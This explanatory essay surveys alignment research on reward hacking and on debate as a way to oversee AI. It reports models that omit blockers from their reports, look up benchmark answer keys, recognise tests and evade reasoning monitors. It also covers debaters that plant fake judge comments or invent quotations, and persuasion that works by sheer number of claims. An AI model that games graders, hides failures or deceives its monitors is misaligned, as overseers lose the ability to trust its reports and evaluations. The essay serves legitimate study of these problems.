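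By contrast, OpenAI observed very little successful reward hacking in the stretch of o3's training that Højmark and colleagues examined, and found no misaligned behaviour when it ran some of the tests from Anthropic's study. Anthropic's result concerned models that had learned to cheat successfully, so the two findings are compatible. OpenAI's findings suggest that a model can become more sensitive to its grader without cheating much in training.

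### Obstacles missing from reports

Like the assistant that hid its error messages, a model can gain by leaving failures out of its reports, even if the grader sometimes notices. Suppose it can't find a file of sales figures, so it fills in an estimate. A grader gives 0.9 to a report that looks complete and 0.5 to one that admits the file was missing. If the grader discovers a hidden gap 30% of the time and then gives 0, hiding it earns 0.63 on average. Honesty pays better only if the grader catches more than 44% of such omissions. (These numbers are invented.)

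In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported behaviour of this kind in two new models. Both scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these failures by adding instructions to Codex, its programming agent. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses them under the heading "Blocker Deception".

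As with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, the success of new instructions suggests that the fault was mostly in reporting. It is less clear that training rewarded the omissions, because OpenAI says the new models use fewer tokens on demanding tasks, and a model that writes less may leave out bad news along with everything else. To separate these explanations, someone could compare how often the models omit obstacles with how often they omit equally important good news.

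Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks the new Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is a blogger's impression from using the model and reading other people's reactions, but it is what we would expect from a model that represents graders better than it represents users' wishes.

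### Recognising tests

A model may also score higher if it can tell when someone is testing it. Rogero describes a case from March 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 was answering difficult research questions on the web. In 18 runs, it tried to identify the benchmark the questions came from and find the answer key, and it succeeded in two.

OpenAI measured how often o3 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. During the capabilities training described above, the rate on such tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. OpenAI also tracked "metagaming", a broader category covering any reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the scenario. Metagaming increased on alignment tests and on difficult engineering tasks.

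Metagaming is much rarer in ordinary use. In early 2026, OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal Codex conversations and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These figures include only what models wrote in their reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations that found signs the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

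A model that always suspected a test would be right in every test without distinguishing tests from ordinary use. The low rates of suspicion in ordinary use suggest that models can tell the two apart to some extent, although OpenAI's measures and models differ too much for an exact comparison. Models also make mistakes about what a test rewards. OpenAI describes cases in which a model correctly identifies an alignment test but concludes that it should follow every instruction, including dangerous ones.

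The cause of the increase is disputed. OpenAI suggests that reasoning about grading helps a model earn reward in many environments, so reinforcement learning selects for it. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. In another test, the model mentioned being evaluated more often only when it had a reason to underperform, which suggests that it raised the subject when doing so was useful.

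Alternatively, more capable models may be better at noticing when a scenario is contrived. This fits another OpenAI finding, that o3 never mentioned alignment tests during ordinary capability tests. But it doesn't easily explain why metagaming also increased on the engineering tasks. Højmark and colleagues expect both causes to matter, because a model that knows more about its situation can discover what a grader rewards with less training. To settle the question, developers would have to compare equally capable models that had different amounts of reinforcement learning.

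Improvements in alignment are harder to interpret when a model can recognise tests. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of runs on difficult or impossible tasks, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI found a smaller improvement in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, where Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Astra may be better behaved, especially in situations like those OpenAI trained it for, but it may also have recognised that the first, more artificial test was a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

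In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the next system card more pessimistically. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, so he thinks similar scores on alignment tests mean developers are losing ground. OpenAI also found that, in some tests, Astra was better at evading monitors of its reasoning.

Further training can make visible signs of metagaming much rarer. In one test, which tempts a model to falsify a log, the late version of o3 engaged in metagaming 54.9% of the time and misbehaved 95.2% of the time. In the released model, these rates were 2.7% and 0.7%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the released model had started to behave well for the intended reasons or had only stopped writing about the grader.

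## Does debate make the truth the winning side?

An assistant that hides a missing file from its grader succeeds if nobody tells the grader. Debate adds a second model that has an incentive to tell the grader, which acts as the judge. The reward still depends only on the judge's verdict, but Irving and colleagues hoped that training on this game would favour the truth, because in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim, which may hold for some judges and questions but not others.

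### One path through an argument

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full case for either place would include the weather, the beaches and a huge number of replies to replies. A debate follows one path through these arguments, ending at a claim that the judge can check. If both debaters always make their best move, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree of arguments. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate the moves of professional Go players can still tell who won by counting the score.

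Unlike in a school debate, each model chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. A debater also needs to refute only one of its opponent's points, however many there are.

To make the argument precise, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which means roughly that its running time stays manageable as questions get longer. By itself, H can answer the questions in the class P. If one model proposes a solution and H checks it, the class grows to NP. With two perfect debaters taking turns, the first one wins a debate about question q exactly when

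∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, there is an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever the opponent says next, the first debater has a reply, and so on, until H accepts. With polynomially many turns, this covers all of PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many primes there are below a billion. Alice gives a total and a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and Bob picks one he says is wrong. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check the addition and whether that number is prime, so Alice's best strategy is to give the true total at the start. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for any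 problem debate can decide, the number of places in the debate that the judge must inspect grows only logarithmically with the question's length.

Irving and colleagues also tried a simple version of the game. The judge was a small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. In the debate, an honest player claimed the true digit, a liar committed to a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The honest player won on 88.9% of images, but on only 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a digit. Even when they had to commit, liars did well at passing off other digits as 8s and 9s. This was probably because players could reveal only pixels with ink in them, so an honest player couldn't refute an 8 by showing blank paper where a stroke should be.

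### The windowpane debate

Now suppose two models debate whether glass flow explains the thick bottoms of old windowpanes. The judge comes from the same population as the raters, seven in ten of whom believe the myth. The honest side points out that Roman glass jars are far older than the windows and haven't slumped. With probability v, the judge can verify this point and decides correctly. Otherwise the judge follows their prior belief, which is right 30% of the time. The honest side therefore wins with probability

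v + 0.3(1 − v) = 0.3 + 0.7v

The honest side wins more than half of debates only when v is above 2/7, or about 29%. A model trained only to win should argue for whichever side wins more often, so a small change in v can reverse its answer. When v is 28%, the honest side wins 49.6% of debates and the myth is the better choice, but when v is 30%, the honest side wins 51%.

The threshold is higher if the dishonest side can also produce a point that seems to hold up when checked, such as a photograph of a pane that is thick at the bottom. If this fools the judge with probability w, the honest side wins with probability v + 0.3(1 − v − w), which is more than half only when v is above (2 + 3w)/7. With w at 20%, the threshold is 37%.

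Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. In this example, belief bias lowers v. One remedy they suggest is a majority vote of several judges, but voting helps whichever side is already more likely to win. When v is 50%, a single judge is right 65% of the time and a majority of three independent judges is right 72% of the time. When v is 20%, those figures are 44% and 41%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, credits Irving and Askell with the general idea that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability.

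### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people debated physics questions under rules like these. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop most of these tactics.

One problem was that a debater could win by overstating a probability. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and an honest debater says so while a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored probabilities with a proper scoring rule. Under log loss, the honest debater's average loss is 0.098 nats and the dishonest one's is 0.184, because the dishonest debater is penalized heavily in the 2% of cases where the claim is false.

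They had no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false conclusion with an argument of 100 steps, all of which have to be true. One step is false, but neither debater knows which. The honest debater knows from other evidence that the conclusion is false, but can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A judge with time to check one random step will find nothing wrong 99% of the time. A sound argument of 100 steps would look almost the same, because a dishonest opponent could also insist that it contained a mistake. The judge would have to check 90 steps to have a 90% chance of finding the flaw, so the debate would save hardly any work.

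Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be composite, although nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that it is prime by asserting that it has no prime factor below some number X, and none between X and the square root of RSA-2048. One of these statements must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one was false could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the judge could learn that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. But they constructed less obvious arguments of this kind for all the physics questions they were studying.

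A debater can build a flawed argument without knowing where the flaw is. It picks a claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if its answer were wrong. It argues from that claim to its answer, then defends the claim with another one chosen the same way, and so on.

The PSPACE theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with real debaters, we can essentially trust only what the debaters have enough computing power to verify. That limit excludes a lot of knowledge. A doctor who has seen thousands of patients may be justifiably 90% sure of a diagnosis but unable to write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step.

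### Doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed two protocols for debaters with limited computing power. In doubly-efficient debate (2023), one debater writes out a computation in steps that a person could judge, and the other points to the first step it thinks is wrong. The judge checks only that step. An honest debater can find any mistake by redoing the computation, which takes a manageable amount of work, and a dishonest debater gains nothing from exponentially more computing power.

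But the debaters must be able to write out the whole computation. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of a computation that people can judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short. For example, a model might recognise a forged painting at once from patterns it has learned, while a justification that anyone could check step by step might run to millions of lines. The debaters could avoid writing all of this out by splitting the problem into parts and exploring only one of them, but that brings back obfuscated arguments.

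*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a form of debate in which a prover splits its claim into subclaims and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and the debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches something the judge can check. The prover gains by exposing errors in the estimator's probabilities.

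Suppose the prover presents 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 99% probability of being true. These probabilities imply that one subclaim is false on average, so the estimator can reject the conclusion without finding the flaw. The prover can pick a true subclaim and show that its probability should have been 100%, but that exposes an error of only one percentage point. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error is at most one in 10,000.

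The guarantee is that an honest prover has a positive expected reward and a dishonest one doesn't, but it depends on strong assumptions. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) lists three. The estimator must respond as well as possible to the prover's strategy. The claim must have a proof that breaks down into parts the judge can check. And the argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion much.

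Requiring stability excludes some honest arguments. If an argument depends on 100 independent subclaims, all true, and the estimator gives each a probability of 99%, the estimated probability that all of them hold is only 37%. The protocol stops obfuscated arguments from winning, but a true conclusion that depends on a long chain of steps may not win either. The protocol suits conclusions that have many separate lines of support and would survive the loss of any one of them, such as the claim that glass doesn't flow.

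Guan and Hou tried to train language models on this protocol, using questions about long stories. They rewarded the estimator based on its Brier score, with a stronger AI judging whether each subclaim was true. The training didn't work with 1-billion-parameter models. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover hardly changed. Its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better.

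The paper concludes that the incentives in the theory don't carry over to gradient-based training, and that the failure isn't merely due to scale. I don't think the experiment can show this. The models were tiny, the debates were shallow, and the prover was updated only every fifth iteration. That gave it about 20 updates in a run of 100 iterations, which may have been too few to train it.

### Training models to win

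The best evidence about training comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model replaces human raters. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition maths problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which never saw the correct answers and was not itself trained.

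The same model played both solver and critic. The solver wrote a solution, and the critic had up to 150 words to argue against it. The judge voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the fraction r of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r. In a baseline without a critic, the judge read only the solution. Another run replaced the judge with a program that knew the correct answers.

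| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| Program with the correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the program. Debate made a larger difference after the peak. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to add comments to its solutions written as if by the judge or the critic. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments, and by 60% almost all did. With a critic, the solver didn't learn to do this, the judge's verdicts tracked correctness for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Staying near the peak matters because developers without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

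Debate training also used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning might explain part of the delay in reward hacking, though it explains the higher peak less easily. The peaks differ only slightly, and the debate figure pools four runs with somewhat different settings.

The critic didn't become honest. It was usually instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By late in training it rarely conceded, and it had learned to object to ambiguous wording as well as real gaps. A critic told to present the strongest case against every solution ended up behaving the same way. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained through debate will probably learn to exploit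 the judge unless something restricts them.

A critic can behave this badly while the solver still learns to be right, because the solver's incentive to be right is

P(judge accepts | right answer) − P(judge accepts | wrong answer)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest critiques lead the judge to accept 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, while bluffs reduce these figures to 30% and 10%. With bluffs, the judge rejects most right answers, but a right answer is still 20 percentage points more likely to be accepted than a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar result in a concurrent experiment on easier problems, where the solver's accuracy rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

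They saw a similar pattern when they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge. The solver's replies weren't models of honest argument, since they used capital letters and accusations, but the judge went back to examining the mathematics.

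In another test, the solver was prompted to give wrong answers. Training soon overrode this instruction, and the solver's peak accuracy was about the same as without it. But when the critic was prompted to mislead the weakened judge, it kept inventing errors throughout training. Giving correct answers was the solver's easiest way to win this game, while the critic had easier ways to win than criticizing honestly.

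Earlier experiments trained debaters to argue assigned sides. Radhakrishnan's 2023 experiment didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported a gain of about 4%. Its debaters had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so the result shows that training made the right side somewhat easier to recognise, but not whether a model that could choose its side would choose the true one.

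### Debates without training

Most experiments on debate test whether it helps a judge, without training any model to win. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a strong model solve a problem and argue for its solution, while a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They then added a critic, which could agree or disagree. They measured macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

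| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points |
| Grid puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points |

A simpler prompt reduced the gain in the top row to 7.3 points. The gains of less than two points could be chance.

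In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked solutions less often once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. The critic helped mainly by leading judges to accept fewer wrong solutions. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't tell whether these differences explain why only some pairs benefited or whether debate just works better with more capable models.

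Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, whereas a reply did help the weakened judge in the training experiment. An untrained critic isn't rewarded for misleading anyone, so a reply may have little to correct. For the same reason, we can't infer from these gains what critics would do after many rounds of training to win.

Older experiments hid information from the judge. In the design that *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes, debaters argue about a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge can't see, and can show the judge quotations that the system has verified. The baseline is "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Michael and colleagues used human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), and judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancy. Khan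 and colleagues used language models as debaters in 2024. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, compared with 60% with no help, and model judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%.

Another 2024 study, led by Kenton, covered maths, programming and logic as well as stories that only the debaters could read. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't significantly outperform asking the weak judge directly. Much of the earlier benefit therefore probably came from the quotations. In the windowpane calculation, a verified quotation raises v, because the judge can trust it without knowing anything about the subject.

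The judge's ability seems to matter too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) states this finding in its title. In its debates, each debater had to defend an assigned statement before a single judge for three rounds and could not concede.

### Persuasion without an opponent

Experiments on one-sided persuasion show what helps a speaker win over an audience when nobody is there to object. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 people in the UK. An AI fact-checker rated the models' claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

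The most persuasive of eight strategies was to provide a lot of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With this strategy, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. The model also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10. At 25 claims instead of 10, a listener would hear about twice as many true claims (15.5 compared with 7.8) and more than four times as many false ones (9.5 compared with 2.2).

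Hackenburg and colleagues also optimised for persuasion directly. They trained a reward model to predict changes of opinion, sampled at least 12 replies at each turn and used the one with the highest predicted effect. With open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. But the false claims didn't seem to cause the persuasion. When the researchers told a model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Rewarding persuasion apparently encouraged models to make more claims without doing much to encourage checking them.

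The same was true when AI competed with experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. When the experimenters restricted the AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it.

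Across the groups in this study, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). The AI's effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

Making many claims could be less effective against an opponent. Under the rules that Irving and colleagues proposed, the opponent can win by refuting any one false claim. This works only if the judge follows the rule and the opponent has room to reply. The critic's win by writing at length suggests that AI judges, too, can be swayed by volume, and neither persuasion study tested what happens when an opponent replies.

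### Knowing the world and knowing the judge

A debater needs information about the subject to find good arguments, and information about the judge to choose among them. Suppose the honest side in the windowpane debate has three sound arguments, which the judge can verify with probabilities (v) of 60%, 20% and 5%. A debater that picks one at random has an average v of 28.3% and wins 49.8% of the time, so arguing for the myth is still slightly better. A debater that knows which argument this judge is most likely to verify wins 72% of the time, which makes honesty the better strategy.

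A model can know the right answer and still fail to convince a judge of it. Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with access to the correct answers. It learned to classify solutions accurately when they rewarded it for that, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to persuade.

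A model can also reuse what it learns about a judge more easily than what it learns about individual problems. Kenton and colleagues repeated their training with a fifth of the problems. When the program with the correct answers provided the reward, the model did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had trained on. When the judge provided the reward, this gap was smaller. They attribute this to the judge making similar mistakes on every question, whereas each problem requires its own mathematics. A model may therefore learn to exploit a judge from relatively few examples, and keep benefiting from this on subjects it knows nothing about.

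One finding on the other side is in the title of *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). If this holds generally, a debater with accurate beliefs has an advantage when arguing for the truth, but a debater that believes the myth would have the same advantage when arguing for it. In self-play, both debaters are copies of one model, so debate is unlikely to correct a misconception they share, as with the reward based on peers' answers.
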